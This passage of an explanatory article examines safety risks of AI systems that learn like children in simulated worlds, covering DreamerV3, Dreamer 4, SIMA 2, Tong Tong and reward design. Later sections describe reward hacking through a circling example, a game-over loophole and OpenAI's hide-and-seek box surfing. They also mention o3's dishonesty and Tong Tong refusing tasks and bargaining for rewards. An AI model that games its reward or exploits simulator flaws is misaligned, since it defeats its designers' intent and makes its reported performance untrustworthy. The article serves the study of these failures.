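# Safety risks of AI systems that learn like children in simulated worlds

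## What a developmental AI in a simulated world is

Developmental AI is artificial intelligence that builds its skills step by step through its own experience, as a child does. Its designers write the learner and set the conditions for its learning, but most of its finished behaviour comes from training. That training often takes place in a simulated world, a computed environment where the system perceives and acts much like a character in a video game. The system can do almost nothing at first, but after enough practice it may walk, handle objects or carry out plans. Safety questions arise throughout its development: what it can do while still unskilled, how its learning can go wrong, what it retains when it grows or leaves the simulation, and what evidence would show that it is safe.

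### From the child machine to developmental robotics

The idea is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how to program a machine to converse well enough to pass for a person. He estimated that about sixty programmers might write an adult mind by hand in fifty years if none of their work was wasted, and he wanted a faster method. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program.

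Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach a machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

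Turing proposed teaching the machine with a punishment signal, which makes the events shortly before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal, which makes them more likely to recur. He thought these signals conveyed too little information for a whole education, so he wanted to add a language in which the teacher could give orders. He also described a problem that safety researchers still face: the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", even if he can predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing expected this to apply most strongly late in the machine's education, when the machine is also most capable.

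Researchers took up the programme systematically only towards the end of the twentieth century, under the name of developmental robotics. The field studies how a robot can learn new skills throughout its working life, by exploring on its own and interacting with people. Its theories come from research on human and animal development. The robot has to learn tasks that its engineers did not know in advance, and what it learns should gradually get harder. In typical projects, a robot learns the shape of its own body, hand-eye coordination, or its first words. Developmental robotics follows one robot through its life, unlike the neighbouring field of evolutionary robotics, which changes populations of robots over generations.

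Physical robots learn slowly and break. A simulation can run faster than real time, and after a fall the experimenter resets it.

### One cycle of learning

Most of the systems discussed here learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, a method called reinforcement learning. For example, a simulated infant body might start on the floor of a simulated room, with a ball a metre away. The designers give a reward of 1 when the ball first moves and 0 at every other time.

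1. The learner observes. The simulator computes where everything is and passes the learner an image, together with the positions of its own joints.
2. The learner acts. A neural network turns the observation into a probability for each possible movement, and the program draws one movement from those probabilities.
3. The learner receives a reward. The simulator works out what the movement does to the room, and the reward function returns a number.
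4. The training program updates the network. It adjusts the network's numerical weights so that movements which led to more reward than usual become more probable, and the others less so.

The first thousand cycles look like twitching. Over millions of them the twitching may turn into crawling. What the updates push upward is the expected discounted reward, which Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write as a sum over time. Spelled out term by term, it is:

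$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^{2}\, r(s_2, a_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T} r(s_T, a_T) \,\big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the policy, the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state of the world. $J(\pi)$ is the score of that policy.
- $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the learner takes there.
- $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking that action in that state.
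- $T$ is the number of the last step; the first is step 0. The dots stand for the steps in between, each with its own reward.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Raising it to the power $t$ makes a reward count for less the later it comes.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, an average over chance. Chance enters because the policy draws its actions from probabilities, and because the world may respond to the same action in different ways.

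Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the ball moves at step 10, the reward adds $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, to the score. If the ball moves only at step 40, the reward adds about 0.015. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the same two rewards add about 0.90 and 0.67, so $\gamma$ determines how far ahead it is worthwhile for the learner to look.

The formula does not account for how the learner earns its reward. The designers wanted it to crawl to the ball, but if it can set the ball rolling sooner by kicking a table leg, the kicking policy earns its reward earlier and scores higher. This is a small example of reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

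### Curriculum, curiosity and two kinds of world

A learner that only twitches may never move the ball, so it has no reward to learn from. Designers can address this with a curriculum, which is an order of tasks or worlds of rising difficulty. For example, the ball can lie against the learner's hand at first and further away later. Children have something like a curriculum built into their bodies. As Dupoux and colleagues point out, newborns are short-sighted and their muscles work in groups, which limits what they have to see and control. Infants also attend most to sequences of intermediate complexity. Some training programs imitate this by generating new tasks at the edge of what the learner can already do.

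Another way around the problem is intrinsic reward, which the system generates for itself, for example when it meets something new or wrongly predicts what happens next. This gives it a reason to explore a room that offers no other reward yet. Researchers have used intrinsic reward often in video games but much less in robotics. When part of the reward comes from surprise, the designers no longer fully set the goal, because they choose the formula for surprise but not what the system will find surprising.

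Simulated worlds come in two kinds. In a hand-coded world, programmers define the objects and physics, and a game engine computes what happens. In a learned world, a model trained on recordings or past play predicts what the learner will perceive after each action. Genie, a model from Google DeepMind, generates such worlds as video. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, learned an internal simulation of Go and of video games.

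Hand-coded worlds are easier to supervise than learned ones because engineers can read the exact position of every object and set alarms based on it. In a learned world, this information is spread across a neural network's internal values, and the model's mistakes are likely to be worst where it had little training data. Neither kind of world matches reality exactly. The sim-to-real gap is the set of differences that make learned behaviour fail or change outside the simulation.

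### The proposal of Dupoux, LeCun and Malik

The 2026 paper that supplied the formula above is the most detailed recent plan for a machine that learns like a child. Dupoux is a cognitive scientist, LeCun a pioneer of neural networks and Malik a specialist in computer vision. They object that today's AI models learn essentially nothing after release. Human experts choose the data, decide the order of training and check the results, so the learning happens largely outside the machine. Dupoux and colleagues want the machine to do that work itself, and they divide it among three components.

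System A learns from observation. It builds a model of the world by predicting what it will perceive, much as infants learn the sounds of their native language before they can speak it. It handles large amounts of data well, but it cannot choose what to observe next and has difficulty telling causes from coincidences.

System B learns from action, through the reinforcement learning described above. Infants learn to walk this way, rolling and crawling before they stand, with little imitation of adults. System B can find solutions that nobody has shown it, but it needs a great many attempts and a well-specified reward, which natural settings rarely provide.

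System A and System B can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A gives System B a compact representation of the world, predictions to plan with, and an intrinsic reward whenever a prediction fails. System B moves the eyes and body to collect better data for System A.

System M controls the connections between System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. It opens or closes them in response to a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or the body's energy supply, and so controls when the machine explores, plans or replays old experience. It does not handle images or movements itself. Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M should stay fixed throughout the machine's life, like an inherited reflex.

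System M comes from an outer loop modelled on evolution. A set of parameters, $\phi$, serves as a genome. At "birth" it specifies System M and the initial state of Systems A and B. The machine then goes through a simulated lifetime in which A and B learn while M stays fixed. A fitness function scores that lifetime, the outer loop adjusts $\phi$ to improve the score, and a new lifetime begins. Each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point, so Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lifetimes. They call the design a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away.

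Turing imagined an experimenter who judges each child machine and reasons about its faults. In the 2026 design, people write only the fitness function and the environments by hand. Search finds the rest, including the internal signals that will act as rewards during the machine's life. Dupoux and colleagues suggest auditing System M and keeping the power to intervene in it. This is sensible because M decides what the machine learns from, but the auditors would have to interpret a controller that no person wrote.

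The paper raises four ethical concerns. The first is that more adaptable systems are harder to control. The second is that a system that follows internal stand-ins for its objective may pursue them at the objective's expense, as animals do in addiction. The paper calls this alignment hacking. The third is that people may put too much trust in a machine that behaves and learns like a human. The fourth is that a machine guided by signals that work like pain or fear may have moral status.

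### What "immature" can mean

People who call an AI system immature may mean that it is unskilled, easy to change, or still being taught. These traits tend to occur together in small children, but a machine can have some without the others, and each affects safety differently.

Lack of skill limits what a system can do on purpose, though a flailing robot arm can still hurt someone. The easier a system is to change, the less effort it takes to correct. Whether somebody is still teaching the system depends mostly on the people around it, on whether they are watching and can still retrain it or switch it off.

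An immature system in the full sense is early in its training, has few skills, and behaves in ways that further training still changes easily. These traits don't always occur together, so evidence that a system lacks skill does not show that it is easy to correct. A language model that enters an unfamiliar game may play badly even though its habits from earlier training are already hard to change. Skill can also be narrow, as in a program that plays one strategy game at champion level but is helpless elsewhere. Designers can set ease of change directly. Elastic weight consolidation, a technique that Dupoux and colleagues compare to the critical periods of childhood, slows changes to the weights on which earlier tasks depend, so a system can become hard to change in one area while it is still learning in another.

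### Blank-start and pretrained learners

What a learner has already learned before it enters the simulated world matters as much as the world itself. A blank-start learner begins without any human data, including text, and learns only from its simulated world. A pretrained learner starts with a model, usually a large language model, that has already learned from human data.

A "blank" system starts without human data, but it can still have built-in structure. Dupoux and colleagues stress that no animal starts with a randomly wired brain, and their outer loop is meant to give a machine useful structure at birth. Turing's picture of an empty notebook was too simple in this respect.

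The two kinds of learner pose different problems. A pretrained learner already has language, so its teachers can explain what they want through something like the channel Turing asked for. It also knows a great deal about the real world, perhaps including how people test AI systems, and placing it in a simulation does not remove that knowledge. A blank-start learner knows nothing of computers, laboratories or people unless its world contains them. It also has no experience of human norms, and it shares no language with its teachers until it learns one.

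### Who is building such systems

Ineffable Intelligence has made the clearest commitment to the blank start. David Silver, who helped to create AlphaGo and MuZero at Google DeepMind, leads the London company. Huang and Lin of Sequoia Capital, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe its method as "No pre-training. No imitation." The learner is meant to improve endlessly from the consequences of its own actions, in a world made for teaching it. Sequoia has invested in the company, so this is a backer's description of a plan. In Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, the company says it aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, starting with elementary motor skills. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports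 that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion.

Silver is leaving human data behind because he thinks that relying on human knowledge fundamentally limits language models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. He and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have predicted that agents will reach superhuman ability mainly through experience.

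Sutton has since founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, the lab's central conviction is that AI should learn during operation instead of in a single round of training on fixed data. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, sketches a design in which every component keeps learning and the system continually sets itself new subtasks. Oak Lab is building developmental AI, but its founders are sceptical about simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a learner must keep correcting its approximations for as long as it operates. If they are right, no simulation can teach a system everything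 it needs, and a system that passed its safety tests in simulation will keep changing afterwards.

Google DeepMind's agent SIMA 2 uses the company's pretrained Gemini model to act in video games and other virtual worlds. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) takes the comparison with childhood most literally, presenting its system Tong Tong as a virtual little girl.

### The question in dispute

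Simulation is useful because developers can let a learner fail without anyone getting hurt. If a simulated child falls downstairs, they can reset it or replay the fall with a different reward. They can also stop a lifetime that is going badly or discard a whole line of learners. An outer loop that needs millions of lifetimes would be almost impossible to run outside a simulation.

The many trials that simulation allows also create a risk. Training keeps whatever drives score well, and these may not be the ones the designers intended. Dupoux and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected animals for reproductive success. From day to day, animals follow proxies such as play and exploration, which can lead them into harm when their surroundings change. A simulation can likewise produce a very capable agent with goals nobody chose. Failures in simulation do little harm, but they help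 only if they reveal such goals while the learner is still weak and changeable enough for people to correct it.

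## What immature learning systems can do

The danger from an immature learner depends on what it can do, and most of the evidence on that comes from video games. Games can provide scores and unlimited retries, so researchers can use them to compare learners that start with different amounts of human knowledge. DreamerV3 starts with none, Dreamer 4 starts with recordings of people playing, and SIMA 2 starts with a large language model.

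### DreamerV3: Minecraft without human data

Minecraft takes place in a randomly generated landscape of blocks, where the player gathers materials and makes tools. Researchers often use the search for a diamond as a test. Diamonds lie deep underground, and to mine one the player has to make a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one, then a furnace and an iron pickaxe. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

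*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3 as the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, with no human play to copy. It consists of three neural networks. A world model predicts the results of an action, including any reward, a critic estimates how much reward a situation will lead to later, and an actor chooses the actions. While the program plays, the actor learns from sequences of about 15 steps generated by the world model. The critic estimates the reward that would follow after those steps.

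The researchers trained DreamerV3 ten times, each time for 100 million steps of play, or roughly 1,390 hours at 20 steps a second. DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in every run, while the three rival algorithms never found any. But at the end of training, DreamerV3 still found a diamond in only 0.4% of its episodes, each of which could last 30 minutes.

DreamerV3 had no human data, but its designers used their knowledge of the game to shape its reward. They gave it a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond, beginning with the first log. They also simplified the controls for crafting and breaking blocks.

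The discount factor, which was 0.997, shows how much the milestones mattered. A reward that lies $n$ steps ahead counts for $0.997^n$ of its full value:

$$0.997^{333} \approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad 0.997^{24000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-32}$$

At 20 steps a second, 333 steps take about 17 seconds, and 24,000 steps take 20 minutes, the time an experienced player needs. At the start of an episode, the diamond therefore adds almost nothing to the score, and the nearer milestones have to guide the learner from one stage to the next. DreamerV3 can complete a chain of thousands of steps, but this is weaker evidence of planning than if it had chosen a distant goal and worked out a route on its own.

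The same learning program, with the same settings, also did well on more than 150 other tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. Larger versions scored higher and needed less practice. Hafner and colleagues demonstrated a general way of learning but not yet a learner with general skills, since they left a single world model that covers many domains to future research.

### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings

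*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system that learns to play Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. Its training data was 2,541 hours of Minecraft video that paid players recorded along with their keystrokes and mouse movements. The system first learns to predict the video, which gives it a model that can simulate the game. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Finally, it practises by reinforcement learning inside the simulation, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour. The researchers had robots in mind, because it is often unsafe to let a partly trained controller practise on a physical machine.

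Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 60-minute episodes in the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond result does not show that Dreamer 4 plays better than DreamerV3. Dreamer 4 had twice as long per episode and received a prompt for each item in turn, but it also had to use ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, which was harder.

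General knowledge was less useful here than knowledge of the game. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, imitated the same players and made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of episodes. Dreamer 4's representation of the game was a better basis for imitation, even before the agent using it had practised in its learned world.

Dreamer 4 learns from human recordings, so it doesn't start blank, but those recordings cover only Minecraft. The researchers found that its world model could predict the effects of actions nearly as well with keystrokes for only about 100 of the 2,541 hours of recordings as with keystrokes for all of them. It could therefore take most of its knowledge from video alone, and the researchers hope to use general web video in future. A learner trained that way would start with a good deal of information about the real world, even without training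 on text.

### SIMA 2: a language model that plays games

SIMA 2 starts with far more human knowledge than either Dreamer because it is built from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's Gemini (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). Its only input from the game is the screen a player would see, and it acts through 96 keyboard keys and a mouse.

SIMA 2 trained in three research environments (Construction Lab, Playhouse and WorldLab) and seven commercial games: *Goat Simulator 3*, *Hydroneer*, *No Man's Sky*, *Satisfactory*, *Space Engineers*, *Valheim* and *Wobbly Life*. It first learned to imitate human play that the team had paired with written instructions. The team added examples with suitable reasoning and dialogue from a larger Gemini model, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check.

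In these environments, SIMA 2 about doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to that of experienced human players. The human scores are somewhat low because the players had to meet the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds. SIMA 2 was weaker at combat and gathering resources.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in games it had not trained on. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, and in a set of Minecraft tasks, it beat SIMA 1 by over 10%. It completed tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. The team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a human newcomer but warns against reading much into the comparison. The human players learned a new game's rules within two or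 three tasks, after which they no longer counted as newcomers.

In a third unfamiliar game, *The Gunk*, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions. It could also find its way to landmarks in photorealistic streets and landscapes that Genie 3 generated. The team judged both results by watching and did not publish success rates.

### How SIMA 2 trains itself

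Human players are expensive, so the team tried letting SIMA 2 learn from its own play. Two further Gemini models take over the teacher's work, in a repeating loop:

1. A task setter looks at the current state of the game and gives an instruction that SIMA 2 can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. A reward model watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100. It looks at whether SIMA 2 completed the task and whether it did anything unnecessary. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
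4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the loop begins again.

The task setter can also see which skills score badly and assign more practice in them, so it produces a curriculum as it goes.

In the game ASKA, the team first ran the loop on a fixed set of tasks, such as picking berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for hours. The same kind of Gemini judge supplied both the reward and these scores, so part of the gain may come from behaviour that the judge scores higher even though the play is no better.

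A second experiment is less open to this doubt. This time the task setter chose the tasks, focusing on skills that advance the game. A person then instructed the retrained agent to work through ASKA from the beginning. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The team also trained SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3, which generates interactive scenes from a text description or a starting image, so nobody has to program each new place to practise. SIMA 2 trained in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. It improved on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more, and also did better on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not trained. The tasks mainly involved finding the way to something. Genie 3 is less suited to teaching tool use, because it offers only camera movements and one general "interact" button,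 and Hafner and colleagues report that models of its kind still have difficulty simulating the precise physics of objects.

The SIMA Team describes this as learning new skills from scratch, which is true only of the particular skills. No person demonstrates the new tasks, but the player, the task setter and the judge are all Gemini models trained on human data. The team also reports that SIMA 2 has trouble with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning, and that its memory of recent events is short because it has to react quickly. Precise control and reliable understanding of complicated scenes are also unsolved.

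### A beginner at games that can still write code

Before any game training, Gemini failed at nearly all tasks in these worlds. Across the ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the more capable Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after the team put considerable work into the prompts. Someone who saw only how they played might think they were very immature systems.

These models can also write computer programs, and they keep most of that ability after training on games. On LiveCodeBench, a test of writing programs from a description, the fully trained SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model. The loss is relative, so a score of 50 would fall to about 46. The losses were larger for competition mathematics (15.4%) and difficult science questions (19.5%). The team does not give the scores, so these figures show how much ability SIMA 2 kept but not how skilled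 it was. SIMA 2 kept most of its base model's coding ability even though it failed more than three quarters of the fixed tasks in ASKA.

A pretrained learner can therefore be a skilled programmer while still a beginner at the game it is playing. Its progress in the game shows how well it has learned to connect what it sees with keys and mouse movements, but is weak evidence of what it could do if a developer gave it a programming tool instead.

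Developers can also make up for an agent's weakness by having a stronger model plan for it. The SIMA Team had Gemini Pro watch the game, keep written notes and send instructions to SIMA 2. The two models built a campfire by following a diagram with several steps. Testing SIMA 2 alone would underestimate what they can do together.

### Tong Tong, the virtual child

BIGAI announced its virtual girl, Tong Tong, in 2024. *Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure* (Yan, 2024) reports that BIGAI trained the system with its own operating system, TongOS2.0, and programming language, TongPL2.0. Press accounts describe Tong Tong straightening a crooked picture frame and cleaning up spills without a direct order. A *Science* photo caption says that the figure, shown with a virtual mother, generates tasks from its "value function". apicciano reproduces the caption in *DeepSeek Creates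 Tong Tong*, a headline that credits the wrong organisation.

The best-known claim, reported in DailyAI's *Chinese researchers unveil a robot toddler named “Tong Tong”*, is that Tong Tong's abilities and behaviour mirror those of a child of three or four. This general comparison is much weaker evidence than a score on a test that children of that age have also taken. It is also hard to interpret, because a program may tidy a room like a four-year-old yet lack most of what a four-year-old understands.

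In 2025, BIGAI presented a newer version, TongTong 2.0, at a forum in Beijing as having the abilities of a child of five or six, according to Al Bawaba's *China unveils first AI child* (2025). It could wipe away stains, take off its shoes and put objects in order. When told to go to sleep and finish some tasks, it refused and asked for rewards first. The source of that refusal matters a great deal for safety, but a stage demonstration cannot show whether it reflected a goal the system had learned or whether the designers wanted a childlike character and trained or programmed it to bargain.

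The South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist* reports that BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, and his team published the Tong Test, a scheme for assessing AI systems, in the journal *Engineering*. But the claims about Tong Tong's age come from announcements and press coverage, not from test results. They deserve less weight than the Dreamer and SIMA 2 results, which come with methods, comparisons and failure rates.

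### What serious harm would require

Being able to find a diamond or tidy a room doesn't make a system dangerous. For a learner to cause serious harm outside its simulation through its own choices, it would need four things:

- **Knowledge of the world outside.** It would have to know something about computers, people or whatever else it was going to affect.
- **A channel to act on that world.** This could be an internet connection, a robot body or a person who follows its advice.
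- **Planning over many steps.** Serious harm usually takes more than one action, and people will try to stop it once they notice.
- **A goal that harm would serve.** The goal need not be hostile. A system that seeks more reward could have a reason to do harm if people stood between it and the reward.

An immature learning system needs only a way to affect the world, such as a moving robot arm, to cause an accident. When someone deliberately misuses the system, that person supplies the goal and perhaps the plan.

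| Requirement | Blank-start learner | Pretrained learner |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world outside | None at first. It can learn only about what its simulated world contains. | Present from the beginning. SIMA 2 brings Gemini's general knowledge into every game. |
| Channel to act on that world | Only its game controls, unless developers add more. It shares no language with people at first. | Often a keyboard, a mouse and conversation with users, plus any tools that developers connect. |
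| Planning over many steps | Develops with practice. DreamerV3 completes long chains when rewards mark the stages. | Can reason in words from the beginning. SIMA 2 is weak at very long tasks, but a larger model can plan for it. |
| Goal that harm would serve | Shaped by rewards in the simulation. It would concern real people only if the learner found out about them. | Shaped by human data, instructions and rewards. It may already concern people. |

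The two kinds of learner differ most in knowledge. For example, SIMA 2's game training was in English, but it can follow instructions in French or Chinese because Gemini, the model it is built on, had already learned those languages.

Developers have more control than the learner over the channel through which it acts. DreamerV3 can select only from a fixed list of game commands, so it has no ordinary way to send an email. SIMA 2 uses the same keyboard and mouse controls that people use for other computer tasks, and its developers suggest that this interface might eventually control a robot. In the experiments, its keystrokes went to games, but developers could connect them to other software without building a new kind of agent.

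Planning is a matter of degree, and neither kind of learner is reliable over long tasks yet. The evidence about goals is weakest, because a system's success rate under test conditions doesn't show what it would pursue if it had more options. Neither the Dreamer nor the SIMA 2 experiments were designed to measure this.

An immature blank-start learner at DreamerV3's level therefore lacks both the knowledge and the channel for serious deliberate harm, and its developers can keep it that way as long as its world stays simple. A pretrained learner has the knowledge from the start, even if it plays badly. Its safety has to depend on its lacking at least one of the other three requirements for such harm, and two of these, planning and goals, are hard to measure.

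Starting without prior knowledge also offers less protection as the simulated world becomes richer. Huang and Lin write that Ineffable Intelligence's system should eventually make major intellectual discoveries. To discover something about physics or medicine, the system would need a simulation that includes them, and it would learn more about the real world from each addition.

### Two views of the pace ahead

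Researchers disagree about how soon a learner could go that far. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. They point out that a robot or animated body can move in roughly 200 to 300 independent ways, and that the number of possible actions grows exponentially with that figure. The Minecraft results also suggest slow progress, since 1,390 hours of practice produced a diamond in one episode out of 250.

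David Silver's company is betting on much faster progress. Huang and Lin report that its mission is "to make first contact with superintelligence". Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that has invested in the company, expects systems that learn continuously and go beyond the limits of human knowledge. Investors have a financial interest in such forecasts, but Silver's record makes this one somewhat more credible. He was central to developing AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself.

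The Dreamer series also gives some reason for optimism. The first version only controlled movement, the second beat human players at Atari games, and the third reached the diamonds. If larger models continue to need less practice, the 0.4% could rise quickly.

Much of the disagreement is about where the tasks and rewards will come from. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero could score every game without human help. In Minecraft, people had to write the milestones. SIMA 2 avoids most of that work by having Gemini set tasks and judge the results, but Gemini learned from human data. A company that wants to train without human data would need another source of tasks and scores that still works when the learner reaches problems nobody has solved.

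## How reward and curiosity go wrong

Any source of reward can end up reinforcing behaviour that nobody wanted. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, argue that choosing what a learner should optimise can be as hard as training it. Hand-written rewards often allow shortcuts. Trained reward models are brittle, and a learner that optimises hard against one can raise its score without doing the task any better. Human ratings are subjective and cost too much to collect at scale.

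### How a learner comes to hack its reward

Reward hacking requires neither bad intentions nor any understanding of the reward. It can arise from the ordinary learning cycle:

1. The designers want a result that is hard to measure or slow to arrive, so they reward something simpler that usually goes with it.
2. The learner tries movements more or less at random, and some of them earn the reward without bringing the result any closer.
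3. The training program makes those movements more likely, because the reward is all it has to go by.
4. The learner now spends more of its time near the shortcut. It gets better at the shortcut and seldom tries anything else.

Suppose that a learner has to complete an obstacle course. Finishing takes 100 steps, pays 20 points and ends the episode. To encourage the learner along the way, the designers add a target worth 1 point, which reappears every 10 steps. The learner can circle around the target for as long as it likes. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the two strategies have these values:

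$$V_{\text{circle}} = 0.99^{10} + 0.99^{20} + 0.99^{30} + \dots = \frac{0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx \frac{0.9044}{0.0956} \approx 9.5$$

$$V_{\text{finish}} = 20 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 20 \times 0.366 \approx 7.3$$

Circling earns more reward than finishing, so the learner circles and never finishes. The training program has worked correctly, and a better one would only have taught the learner to circle sooner.

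The learner may seem too impatient, but more patience makes matters worse. With a discount factor of 0.999, finishing is worth about 18 and circling about 99. In fact, no discount factor makes finishing the better choice. If $q$ stands for the discount over ten steps, finishing wins only when

$$20\,q^{10} > \frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad 20\,q^{9}(1-q) > 1.$$

The left side of the second inequality is largest at $q = 0.9$, where it reaches only 0.77. The designers have to change the points instead, and with a discount of 0.99, a prize of 26 would be enough. A time limit would only partly fix the problem. If the episode ended after 200 steps, a learner that could observe the clock would do best by circling for the first 100 steps and then finishing.

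Even a larger reward for finishing may not help a beginner. The learner will hit the target by chance within a few steps, but it has to complete the whole course to get the larger reward, so it may settle into circling without ever reaching the finish. This looks the same to an observer as circling caused by wrongly set points. The designers have to change the points if those are wrong, but a learner that has never reached the finish needs an easier course to start with or more incentive to explore.

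*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a related loophole in video games. If the learner's expected score includes points earned after "game over", it can collect a reward near the start, lose, restart and collect the same reward again, endlessly. Burda and colleagues closed the loophole by counting game points only up to each game over.

### When a simulator's errors become tools

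A learner can also exploit mistakes in the simulated world itself. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic example, a hide-and-seek game at OpenAI in which teams of learners that started from scratch trained against each other. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a hand-coded world with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The players could move, grab an object, or lock it in place so that only their own team could unlock it.

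The hiders earned 1 point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Players lost 10 points for straying too far from the play area. The researchers gave no reward for touching a box or a ramp, so any use of these objects had to come from the competition.

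The players went through six stages:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them.
3. Some 75 million games later, the seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and jumped in.
4. Within another 10 million games, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they built.
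5. At about 380 million games, the seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and rode it across the floor to the shelter.
6. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last and had not foreseen "surfing", their name for players riding on boxes. In their simulator, the command to move applied a force to the player's body even when the player was off the ground. A seeker standing on a box and holding on to it could therefore push itself along and take the box with it. This would fail in a real room, because the rider would have nothing to push against. Some hiders also ran out of the play area behind a shield of boxes, and other players exploited small inaccuracies in the physics.

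This happens often enough that OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, the company's account of the project, warns others who build such worlds to expect it. Training does not distinguish between a ramp that the designers meant the learner to use and a flaw in the simulated forces that they did not know about. The learner will come to use either one if it raises the score.

Someone who followed only the usual measurements could easily have missed both the exploit and the defence. Surfing only slightly increased how far the boxes moved during play, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues expect that watching the players to judge progress will become impractical as simulated worlds grow.

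In a learned world, the flaws are the world model's wrong predictions. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, training inside it will push the learner towards that place. Dreamer 4's penalty for straying from human play probably limits this, but a learner that starts blank has no human play to stay close to.

Reward hacking has also persisted in much more capable systems, which suggests that greater ability alone has not removed the problem. In the comments on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, a reader cites two language models released in 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, as evidence about reward hacking. Byrnes attributes o3's dishonesty to a minor fault in its training setup, which he expected companies to correct soon. Because these are pretrained models and not learners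 in a simulated world, they do not show how often flaws like box surfing occur today.

### When surprise is the reward

Intrinsic reward avoids some of these difficulties because the designers don't have to place points around the world. In the most common version, the learner predicts what will happen next and receives a bonus when it is wrong:

$$r_t = e_t + i_t, \qquad\qquad i_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^{2}$$

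Here $r_t$ is the total reward at step $t$, $e_t$ is the ordinary reward from the task, and $i_t$ is the curiosity bonus. The learner predicted the observation $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ for the next step and received $s_{t+1}$. Both are lists of numbers, and the squared double bars mean that the program squares each difference between them and adds up the results.

The bonus should fade as the learner gets to know a place, so that it moves on to unfamiliar ones. But as Burda and colleagues explain, a prediction can be wrong for four reasons. The learner may have seen too few similar cases. The outcome may depend on chance. The learner may lack information it needs, or its model may be too simple to predict the outcome. Or training may have failed to find the best predictions the model could make. The formula rewards all four kinds of error, although only the first is a sign of novelty.

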